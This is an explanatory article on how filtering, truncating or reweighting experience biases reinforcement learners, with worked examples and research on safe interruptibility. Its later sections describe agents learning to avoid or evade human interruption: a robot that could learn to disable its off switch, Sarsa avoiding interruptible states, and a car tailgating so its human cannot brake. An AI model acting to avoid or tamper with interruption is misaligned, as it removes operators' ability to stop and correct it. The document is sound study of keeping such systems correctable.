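# How discarding or filtering experience biases what reinforcement learners come to value

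## How a reinforcement learner turns experience into values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots. The program learns from a record of past attempts, which people usually alter first. They discard runs that crashed, stop runs that go on too long, and make some runs count for more than others. This often does no harm, but it can change which actions the program ends up preferring. The effect depends largely on whether a run's outcome influenced its chance of being used for training.

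### States, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, introduce the basic terms with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A cut-down version keeps the arithmetic small. The robot's *state* is its battery charge, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans or, when the charge is low, to go back to its dock. After each step it receives a *reward*, always a single number: +2 for a search that finds two cans, 0 for docking, and −3 if the battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue the robot. Suppose a search on low battery ends that way half the time. (The textbook's robot can also wait for people to bring it cans, and its working life has no end. The two cans and the even odds are made up for illustration.)

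An *episode*, or *trajectory*, is one recorded run, here from a full battery to docking or rescue. Take a bad one:

1. Battery high, search, reward +2. The battery drops to low.
2. Battery low, search, reward +2. The battery stays low.
3. Battery low, search, reward −3. The run is over.

The *return* from a given step is the total reward that follows it, with later rewards usually shrunk by a *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The return $G_t$ from step $t$ is therefore the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after:

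$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

This lets us calculate returns backwards from the last search. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last search has a return of −3, the second has $2 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -0.7$, and the first has $2 + 0.9 \times (-0.7) = 1.37$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, so the second search would have a return of 2 and look like a success.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

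$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s,a]$$

The value of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. Searching on low battery is worth −0.5 if the robot will dock at the next opportunity, and about −0.91 if it always searches until it goes flat. Docking is worth 0, so it is the better choice in both cases. But the learner doesn't know the odds, so it has to estimate these values from recorded runs. If an engineer had deleted every run that ended in a rescue, searching on low battery would seem to collect cans with no risk of needing a rescue.

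### Whole returns and one-step updates

The most direct way to estimate a Q-value, called *Monte Carlo* learning, is to average the returns that followed the action. The example episode contributes 1.37 to the average for searching on high battery. Searching on low battery occurs twice, and Sutton and Barto's chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* describes two ways to handle this. First-visit averaging includes only the −0.7, while every-visit averaging includes both the −0.7 and the −3. Either way, the learner has to wait for the episode to end, because the return isn't complete until then.

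One-step methods don't wait. They take the one reward that has just arrived and fill in the rest of the return with an estimate the learner already holds (*bootstrapping*, in the jargon). Two rules of this kind are standard. Sarsa, which gets its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, is

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t,A_t)]$$

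and Q-learning is

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)]$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. They differ in a single term. Sarsa plugs in the estimate for the action the robot actually took next, and Q-learning plugs in the highest estimate available in the next state, whatever the robot did.

Suppose the current estimates are 1 for searching on high battery, −1 for searching on low battery and 0 for docking, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first step of the episode then moves the first of those estimates to three different places:

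| Method | What the estimate moves towards | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | the full return, 1.37 | 1.185 |
| Sarsa | 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Q-learning | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 1.5 |

Repeating the same experience does not always close these gaps. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight episodes and no actions. One episode starts in state A, moves to B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B; six end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Monte Carlo learning values A at 0, because the only return observed from A was 0. One-step learning, run over the same eight episodes until it settles, values A at 3/4, because A always led to B and B paid off six times in eight. If the states capture everything relevant, the one-step value should predict new data better. But one-step learning also spreads the effect of a missing episode to other states. Deleting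 the episode that started in B and ended with reward 0 raises the one-step value of A to 6/7, even though the only episode that visited A is unchanged, while the Monte Carlo value stays at 0.

Q-learning's max term tends to inflate its value estimates, because the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a choice between ending at once for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, where each action's reward averages −0.1 but varies widely. Moving on is always a mistake, yet Q-learning strongly favours it at first because some of the actions happen to have given high rewards so far.

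### Changing the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the step of choosing actions by their Q-values. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, its weights) so that actions followed by good returns become more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(G_t - b(S_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t|S_t,\theta)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action likelier. The bracket is the *advantage*, the return minus a reference level $b$ called the *baseline*, and it decides how far to go and which way. (With discounting, the textbook version also multiplies the step by $\gamma^t$.)

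Suppose the robot on low battery searches and docks with equal probability, and the baseline in that state is −0.3, roughly that policy's average return. The two low-battery searches in the example have advantages of −0.4 and −2.7, so both make searching less likely. A run in which the robot docks earns nothing, but its advantage is +0.3, so docking becomes more likely. The same reward can therefore reinforce or discourage an action, depending on how it compares with the baseline.

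A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all actions sum to one whatever $\theta$ is, so the baseline's contributions cancel. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates, which can make learning much faster.

Policy-gradient methods are the ones most used to train language models after their initial training on text, according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. A common source of baselines used to be a second network, about as large as the model itself, that learned to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).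 The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, a checker or a scoring model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises or lowers the probability of each response according to $A_i$. It keeps its steps small by capping how much any one response can change the policy and, optionally, by penalizing drift from a reference model.

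Suppose a model trained with GRPO gives eight answers to a maths question, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If seven are right, each right answer gets about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt even before anyone applies a filter. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for prompts that are too easy or too hard.

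Including each response's own reward in the mean it is compared with hardly matters. A related method, RLOO, compares each response only with the others, which adds no bias because the baseline is then independent of the response, as *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains. GRPO's numerator is the same quantity multiplied by a constant, $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger concern, because it doubles the differences in the four-four group but triples them in the seven-one group, giving lopsided prompts extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. It also finds a length bias, because each response's contribution is divided by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a variant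 called Dr. GRPO that fixes both biases.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the method step by step and shows that when only the final output earns reward, every token in a response gets identical credit. If an answer reasons soundly for two pages but makes a mistake in the last line, training penalizes every word equally.

### Whose experience it is

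Sutton and Barto call learning *on-policy* when the learner evaluates or improves the same policy that produces its data, and *off-policy* when the two differ. In the off-policy case, the policy that acts is the *behaviour policy* and the one being learned about is the *target policy*. Sarsa is on-policy, while Q-learning is off-policy because its max term makes the target a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the data may come from a different policy.

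Off-policy learning requires, at a minimum, *coverage*, which means that the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action the target policy might take. A learner can't find out what docking is worth from a robot that never docks, however much data the robot collects. The proof that Q-learning converges to the optimal values likewise assumes that every state-action pair keeps being updated. A filter can break that assumption as easily as a narrow behaviour policy can.

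The source of the data also matters in practice. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a model on correct answers from a frozen starting version of itself with training it on fresh correct answers from the current version. The two methods performed similarly early on, but fresh answers gave clearly better results later, when the current model differed substantially from the starting version.

Collecting fresh data takes time and computation, though, and off-policy methods can reuse old data. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), which the learner samples for its updates. A well-known example is in DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and which DeepMind researchers trained on 49 Atari video games. DQN saved each transition and drew a small batch uniformly at random for each update. It could therefore use each transition many times, and consecutive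 updates no longer came from near-identical moments of play. *RePO* adds a replay buffer to GRPO, which otherwise needs several new responses for each prompt.

### Removal, truncation and reweighting

People alter a learner's experience in three basic ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how all three were used to make the language model of the same name.

*Removal* leaves some experience out. Midway through training, DeepSeek's engineers had the model write candidate answers, kept the best, and trained it further on those. This procedure, known as rejection sampling, deliberately selects experience by its outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the set came to about 800,000 samples, including some non-reasoning material.

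*Truncation* cuts a trajectory off at a time or length limit. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor to DeepSeek-R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, the engineers capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. Performance and response length both jumped when the cap was raised.

*Reweighting* keeps the experience but changes how much it counts. The engineers collected 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches for successive updates. By the last batch, the model had changed slightly since generating the responses, so GRPO multiplies each response's contribution by an *importance weight*, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio depends on the two policies and the text, not on the reward.

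### Three senses of "value"

What a learner "comes to value" can mean its numerical estimates, the policy it adopts on its task, or, for a language model, its broader dispositions (how it tends to behave on prompts unlike those in training). Each can change without the others changing.

Estimates can be badly wrong without affecting behavior. Adding 10 to both of the robot's low-battery Q-values doesn't change which is higher, so a robot that picks the higher one still docks. Raising only the value of searching, from −0.5 to 0.1, makes it stop docking. Even correct estimates don't guarantee good behavior. In an experiment in Sutton and Barto, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, receiving −1 per step and −100 for stepping over the edge, and picks a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the values of the optimal route, which runs along the edge, but keeps falling off because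 of the random moves. Sarsa, whose estimates take those moves into account, settles on a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training. If the randomness gradually fades out, both end up on the optimal route. GRPO has no learned value estimates, so of the first two, only the policy exists in that kind of training.

The evidence so far for separating dispositions from the trained policy is more modest. *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning on questions from only two sets of maths problems, and the model improved on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, yet it began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's engineers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. These are changes in skill and habit, which are very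 different from honesty or a willingness to cheat. But they show that a model can change in ways its reward did not specify, and a filter that leaves scores on the training task unchanged could also have such effects.

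## When deleting experience is harmless and when it is not

Suppose an engineer flips a coin for each of the can-collecting robot's runs and deletes the run if the coin lands heads. The learner's estimates become noisier but are still right on average. Now suppose the engineer deletes only the runs that ended in a rescue. For a robot that docks at the next opportunity, searching on low battery then appears to be worth 2, when its real value is −0.5. The same bias arises if those runs are lost by accident because a dying battery corrupts the log file.

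### The bias in an average of kept returns

Let $G$ be the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and let $K$ be 1 if the run reaches the learner and 0 if it doesn't. A Monte Carlo learner averages the returns of the kept runs only. Multiplying $G$ by $K$ turns the deleted returns into zeros, so that average is, in expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a,\text{kept}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[GK \mid s,a]}{P(\text{kept} \mid s,a)}$$

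The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The numerator therefore equals $\mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a]\,P(\text{kept} \mid s,a) + \text{Cov}(G,K \mid s,a)$, and dividing gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a,\text{kept}] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a] + \frac{\text{Cov}(G,K \mid s,a)}{P(\text{kept} \mid s,a)}$$

The last term is the bias. It is positive if high-return runs are more likely to be kept, negative if low-return runs are, and zero if the chance of being kept does not depend on the return.

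The robot's low-battery searches return +2 or −3 with equal probability. If all the rescue runs disappear, the covariance is 1.25 and half the searches survive, so the bias is 1.25/0.5 = 2.5, which takes the estimate from −0.5 to 2. Losing only some of the rescue runs can also change the robot's behaviour. If each rescue run survives with probability $k$, the estimate is $(2-3k)/(1+k)$. This is above 0, the value of docking, whenever $k$ is below 2/3, so the robot stops docking if it loses slightly more than a third of the rescue runs.

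A filter can depend on outcomes and still leave the average unchanged, for example by discarding the best 5% and the worst 5% of a symmetric set of returns. If a filter biases every action's estimate equally, the learner still makes the same choice.

An action's outcome includes everything that follows it, even the learner's own later actions, so a filter can depend on outcomes without appearing to. Suppose the engineer deletes every run that contains a low-battery search, regardless of how the search turned out. The learner then has no data on low-battery searches, but the deletion also affects its estimate for searching on *high* battery, one or more steps earlier. In the surviving runs, the robot docked as soon as its charge fell, so their average return reflects a more cautious policy than the one the robot followed.

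### What a one-step learner sees

One-step methods learn from single transitions, so a filter misleads them by changing how often each next state seems to follow an action. If a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ survives with probability $k(s,a,s')$, the odds in the learner's data are

$$P(s' \mid s,a,\text{kept}) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,k(s,a,s')}{\sum_x P(x \mid s,a)\,k(s,a,x)}$$

When the keep probability depends only on the state and action, it is the same for every next state, so it cancels. An engineer can throw away 90% of the low-battery searches at random without changing the apparent odds of a rescue. When the keep probability varies with the next state, it doesn't cancel, and the next states that are kept more often look more common than they are. Likewise, if it varies with the reward, the rewards that are kept more often look more common than they are.

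Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this rule in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. They estimated a target policy's value from trajectories whose records stop partway. If the chance of a record stopping depends only on the current state and action and on earlier history, estimates from the remaining steps converge to the right value. If it also depends on the next state or reward, the estimates can be biased. Statisticians call the first kind of missing data *ignorable* and the second *nonignorable*.

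Whether deleting experience is harmless can depend on a single time step. In the simulations, a high reward made a trajectory more likely to break off. When this was the reward from the previous step, the uncorrected estimate was off by an average of −0.03 over 250 datasets of 500 trajectories each, which is well within the noise. When it was the reward about to be recorded, the average error was −0.60. More data made the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around the wrong value. The 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 trajectories and 82% of the time with 1,000.

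Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the surviving data alone which case applies. In their example, people rate only the films they enjoy, so comedy and horror can both end up with five stars, and a recommender might treat them as equally popular. Someone would have to know how the records were produced to discover that the low ratings are missing.

They also note an exception for cases where the state and action fully determine the next state and reward. Filtering on the next state is then equivalent to filtering on the state and action, so it does no harm unless it removes all the data for an action. The exception doesn't apply to the robot, because its low-battery searches can end in two different ways.

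### Deleting interrupted episodes

People sometimes have to stop a learning agent partway through a task. They usually don't want the agent to treat the interruption as part of the task, since it might then learn to avoid being stopped. In a footnote to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted episode to prevent this is also likely to introduce a bias. They cite a small example in which the agent ends up choosing the action that leads to interruptions.

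The agent starts in state $s_0$ and can take action $a$ or $b$. The true values are $Q(s_0,b) = \gamma/2$ and $Q(s_0,a) = \gamma/3$, so $b$ is better. The transitions and rewards below are a reconstruction that reproduces those values:

- Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with no immediate reward. From there, whatever the agent does, it moves with equal probability to $s_3$, for a reward of 0, or to $s_4$, for a reward of 2/3.
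- Action $b$ leads to $s_2$ with no immediate reward, and the next step earns 1/2.

State $s_1$ is therefore worth 1/3, the average of 0 and 2/3, and discounting by one step gives $\gamma/3$ for action $a$.

Now suppose an operator interrupts the agent every time it enters $s_3$, and the engineers delete the whole episode. In the remaining data, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$, so its estimated value doubles to 2/3 and the estimate for $a$ rises to $2\gamma/3$. The estimate for $b$ stays at $\gamma/2$, because $b$ never leads to $s_3$. The agent switches to $a$, and the operator has to interrupt it half the time, whereas $b$ would have required no interruptions. A Monte Carlo learner also overestimates $a$ by $\gamma/3$, which is the covariance between return and survival, $\gamma/6$, divided by the probability that an episode survives, 1/2. More experience doesn't correct the bias, because the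 engineers delete each new interrupted episode too.

The reversal doesn't depend on deleting every such episode. If an episode that enters $s_3$ survives with probability $k$, then $s_1$ appears to lead to $s_4$ with probability $1/(1+k)$, and its estimated value is $(2/3)/(1+k)$:

| Chance of keeping an episode that enters $s_3$ | Apparent chance of reaching $s_4$ from $s_1$ | Estimate for $a$ | Estimate for $b$ | Choice |
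|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33γ | 0.50γ | b |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44γ | 0.50γ | b |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56γ | 0.50γ | a |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67γ | 0.50γ | a |

The choice changes when $k$ falls below 1/3. In the original example the threshold depends on the discount factor, which cancels out here, so the original probably differs from this reconstruction in some detail. The damage comes from deleting the whole episode. If the engineers had deleted only the interrupted step, the data would still include the move from $s_1$ to $s_3$.

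### Weighting the survivors

A standard repair is to weight each surviving episode by $1/k$, where $k$ was its probability of being kept, so that it also stands in for similar episodes that were deleted. Suppose the agent chose $a$ in 100 episodes, and $k = 0.2$ for those that enter $s_3$. About 50 reach $s_4$, and all of them survive. About 50 enter $s_3$, and 10 of them survive. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 5, so together they count as 50, and the weighted average return is again $\gamma/3$.

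This works for any filter because the expected value of $K/k$ for a given episode is 1, so the weighting cancels the filter's effect on average. One-step learners can apply the same weights to single transitions. Wang and colleagues proved that weighted estimates converge to the right value, and in their simulation the weighting cut the average error from −0.60 to −0.02.

The repair requires that the keep probability is never zero and that someone knows it or can estimate it.

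An engineer who wrote the filter knows its keep probabilities, but they are often zero for the episodes it targets. If no episode that enters $s_3$ survives, there is nothing to weight. Keeping a small random share of these episodes fixes this in principle, but a very small share gives erratic results. With a keep probability of 1%, each kept episode counts as 100. If 50 episodes enter $s_3$, there is a 60% chance that none survives, and then the weighted average of the kept returns is as wrong as if the filter deleted every such episode.

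When data go missing for reasons outside anyone's control, the keep probability is usually unknown, and it is hard to estimate because the outcomes it depends on are missing too. Without extra information, estimating it can be impossible, even for someone who knows the general form of both the dropout rule and the outcomes. Wang and colleagues address this with a *shadow variable*, a recorded variable that helps predict the missing outcome but is otherwise unrelated to whether the outcome went missing. They built one into their simulation. In real data, such as the hospital records they also analysed, where patients leave early, an analyst has to argue from subject knowledge that a variable qualifies.

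*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses a case in which only rewards are missing, for instance because a system doesn't record values beyond a certain limit. Accounting for the state and action doesn't remove the bias, because whether a reward is recorded also depends on its size. The method uses future states as shadow variables to recover the average reward without explicitly modeling the probability that a reward is recorded.

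### Why a harmless filter can still matter to a neural network

The rule that filtering on state and action does no harm assumes the learner stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, as in a table. Even then, the rule covers only the average estimate. Discarding some of an action's data makes its estimate noisier, which can worsen Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

A neural network doesn't keep its estimates separate. It has a limited number of weights, and changing them to improve the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Training typically minimizes an average squared error of the form

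$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big[v(s) - \hat{v}(s)\big]^2$$

where $v(s)$ is the true value, $\hat{v}(s)$ is the network's estimate and $\mu(s)$ is the share of the training data that comes from state $s$. If the network can't get every state right, it will be most accurate where it has the most data. A filter on states changes $\mu$, and with it the states in which the network makes its mistakes.

In an extreme case, this can reverse a choice. Suppose searching is worth +1 when the robot's charge is 20% and −3 when it is 10%, and docking is worth 0 at both levels. A table learner searches at 20% and docks at 10%. A cruder learner that can't tell the two levels apart has to give them a single estimate. With equal amounts of data from each, that estimate is −1, so the robot docks at both. If an engineer then deletes 80% of the records from the 10% level, regardless of what happened in them, the estimate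 becomes

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-3)}{1.2} \approx 0.33$$

and the robot searches at both levels, even though every surviving record is a fair sample of what happens at its own charge level.

Real networks can usually make finer distinctions than this, and one flexible enough to fit every state would, given enough data, learn the same values with or without the filter. So how much a filter like this matters depends on how much accuracy the network has to give up in some states to fit others. Weighting each kept experience by one over its probability of being kept would restore the original mix of states, but that mix isn't necessarily the best one. If a mistake at 10% charge is particularly serious, the engineer might want more data from that charge level than the robot would naturally collect.

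### Experience the learner never collects

A learner's experience can be selective even when nothing is deleted, because the learner's actions determine what it finds out next. As a result, underestimates last longer than overestimates. If an option does badly at first through bad luck, the learner avoids it and never discovers the mistake, whereas if an option does well at first through good luck, the learner tries it again and soon finds out what it is really worth.

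Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*. The name recalls Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either. They offered the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour in people and organizations that others attribute to a dislike of risk or change. An adaptive learner can end up avoiding risky and novel options because it repeats whatever has worked so far.

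Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a case small enough to work out in full. A learner has two options, each of which pays 0 or 1. It tries each of them once, then makes a third draw from whichever paid more, choosing option 1 if they tie. Suppose both options really pay 1 half the time, so that the four possible pairs of first results are equally likely:

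| First result of option 1 | First result of option 2 | Third draw | Expected final average for option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Option 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | Option 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Option 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | Option 1 | 0.75 |

The last column averages 0.4375, 1/16 below the true value of 0.5. All of the shortfall comes from the second row. If the learner had tried option 1 again there, the option's expected average would have been 0.25 and the bias would have disappeared. Option 2's average is also 1/16 too low. More generally, Nie and colleagues proved that an option's average is too low in expectation whenever the learner is more likely to try the option again after it does well, provided the learner's choices among the other options meet a further condition.

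In the deletion examples, favouring good outcomes made an action look better than it was because deletion removed the bad results. Here it creates a negative bias, making an option look worse, because a learner that avoids the option keeps the bad result on record and misses the later results that would have diluted it.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the size of the effect. If $\hat\mu$ is the option's average and $N$ is the number of times the learner tried it,

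$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

For option 1 in the example, the covariance is about 0.109 and the expected number of tries is 1.75, which gives −1/16 again.

Trying an option less often after bad early results can be enough to bias a learner against it, even if the learner never avoids it completely. Denrell (2024) shows this in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In one example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because the extra draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. A starting average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws, whereas −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after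 one more.

More careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which start with correct beliefs about how payoffs vary between options and give less weight to small samples. Their estimates are right on average, but most learners still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

A learner that decides what to try next using only what it has already seen can still form biased estimates, but the bias fades as it keeps sampling. This is consistent with the rule that selection based on past history does no harm, because that rule concerns what happens as data accumulate. The bias can last if the learner stops sampling an option. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a greedy learner, which always took the option with the best average so far, could get stuck on an inferior option, and its bias about the best option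 levelled off instead of fading. With lil' UCB, an algorithm that gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried, the bias about the best option soon went to zero, though it could persist for the others.

Denrell and March found that a learner is more willing to try risky and new options when it learns more slowly or less precisely, or recalls past results less reliably. The same conditions also make it more likely to stick with options that really are bad.

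The bias isn't always negative either. Shin and colleagues call the message of Nie and colleagues' title misleading for practitioners, because the proof applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Stopping when the results look good pushes the average up. If an option pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter stops at the first success, the expected sample average is about 0.69 instead of 0.5. Choosing the best-looking option afterwards also pushes the average up, much as Q-learning's max term does. When a learner combines these with adaptive sampling, which pushes the average down, the net bias can go either way.

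*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in language-model agents that write notes to themselves. The experiment used 256 simulated tasks, each with two interchangeable tools of known reliability. A model read about a previous run and wrote a lesson from it, then a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

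This is related to the hot stove effect but isn't a direct instance of it. Each model had ample evidence, since the full log contained at least 180 earlier runs of each tool. Each model also made only one choice, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would keep avoiding the better tool. Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect, and the effect was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Asking the model to judge whether the original decision was sound given what was known at the time reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%.

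## Human interruptions and what the learner makes of them

Deleting interrupted episodes can make an action look better than it is, but leaving them in can make it look worse. Orseau and Armstrong show why with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so the trip earns nothing. If each round trip counts as one turn, going outside is worth 1 in the task the designer intended but only 0.5 in the robot's data, so the robot learns to stay inside.

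The learner has made no error, because a shutdown appears in its data as a move from outside to inside with a reward of 0, just as if a locked gate had turned the robot back. Nothing in the data indicates that a person caused the move, so the learner treats the operator's habits as part of the task. If the robot could also disable its off switch, the same data would make disabling it look worthwhile.

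Deleting the rained-off trips would work in this case, because the rain is unrelated to the reward a trip would have earned. The remaining trips average 1, which is correct. Deletion failed in the earlier example because the operator stepped in only on the branch with low reward. Real operators mostly intervene when something is going wrong, so engineers can't assume that interruptions are unrelated to reward.

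### Turning the interruption into an action

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy changes how the interruption enters the data. The operator's signal temporarily replaces the agent's policy and leaves its observations and rewards alone. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one imposed on it (stop moving, say, or drive back inside), the agent actually follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

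Here $I(s)$ is the chance that state $s$ triggers an interruption signal, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys the signal at time $t$. In the warehouse, the record of a rainy trip now reads "outside, drove back in empty, reward 0". The zero counts against driving back empty, and the estimate for carrying a box stays at 1.

The chance of obeying, $\theta_t$, has to start below one, because an agent that always obeyed in some state would never find out what its own actions do there. But operators want to be obeyed, so $\theta_t$ rises towards one, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. One working schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps.

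The last part of the remedy is the standard for judging the learner. At any point in the agent's interrupted history, the reward it would collect from there if nobody ever interrupted it again is compared with the best achievable reward. If the gap shrinks to zero over time, the agent is *safely interruptible*. The reward it earns while people are interrupting it doesn't count.

Safe interruptibility concerns only whether training gives an agent a reason to tamper with the means of interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

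### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong show that an agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives can fail this standard. Their example has two states, here called X and Y. In X, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and stays in X, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to Y. In Y, action $a$ again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0. The discount rate is 0.5.

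Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is best. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. With interruptions, that policy's return from X is at most

$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.25 \times 2 = 2 - \theta/2$$

which is 1.75 when $\theta = 0.5$ and lower when the agent obeys more often. (It is an upper bound because it ignores every interruption after the first.) Always taking $b$ in X returns $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$ and never exposes the agent to an interruption. A reward maximizer therefore takes $b$. Measured against a future with no interruptions, it gives up 0.2 from every point onwards, and the gap never closes, because the agent never goes back to Y.

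Whether a learning algorithm is biased in this way depends on how it estimates the rest of the return. Suppose both actions in Y lead back to X, and $\theta$ stays at 0.5. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state. The forced $b$ lowers only the estimate for $b$ in Y, so the highest estimate there is still 2, for $a$. In X, Q-learning settles on $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, so it keeps choosing $a$.

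Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that came next, which is forced half the time. It settles on values of 1.9 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$ in Y, which average 1.4. Its estimate for $a$ in X is then $1 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 1.7$, below the 1.8 for $b$, so it learns to avoid Y. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with one change in *Safe-Sarsa*, which draws the next action for its update afresh from the agent's own policy, whatever the operator made the agent do.

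Neither Q-learning nor Safe-Sarsa requires deleting interrupted experience. Interruptions change which actions the agent takes, and so how often each appears in the data, but not what follows from a given action in a given state. The learner therefore still sees each outcome with the correct probability for that state and action, as it does with a filter that depends only on state and action.

### When other learners are interrupted too

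That argument assumes that the state and the learner's action determine the odds of what happens next. This is no longer true with several learners, because the result also depends on what the others do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, despite a small penalty, because this stops Adam from braking. If there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, he can't. Bob's car learned this from interruptions to Adam's car, even though Bob never interrupted his own.

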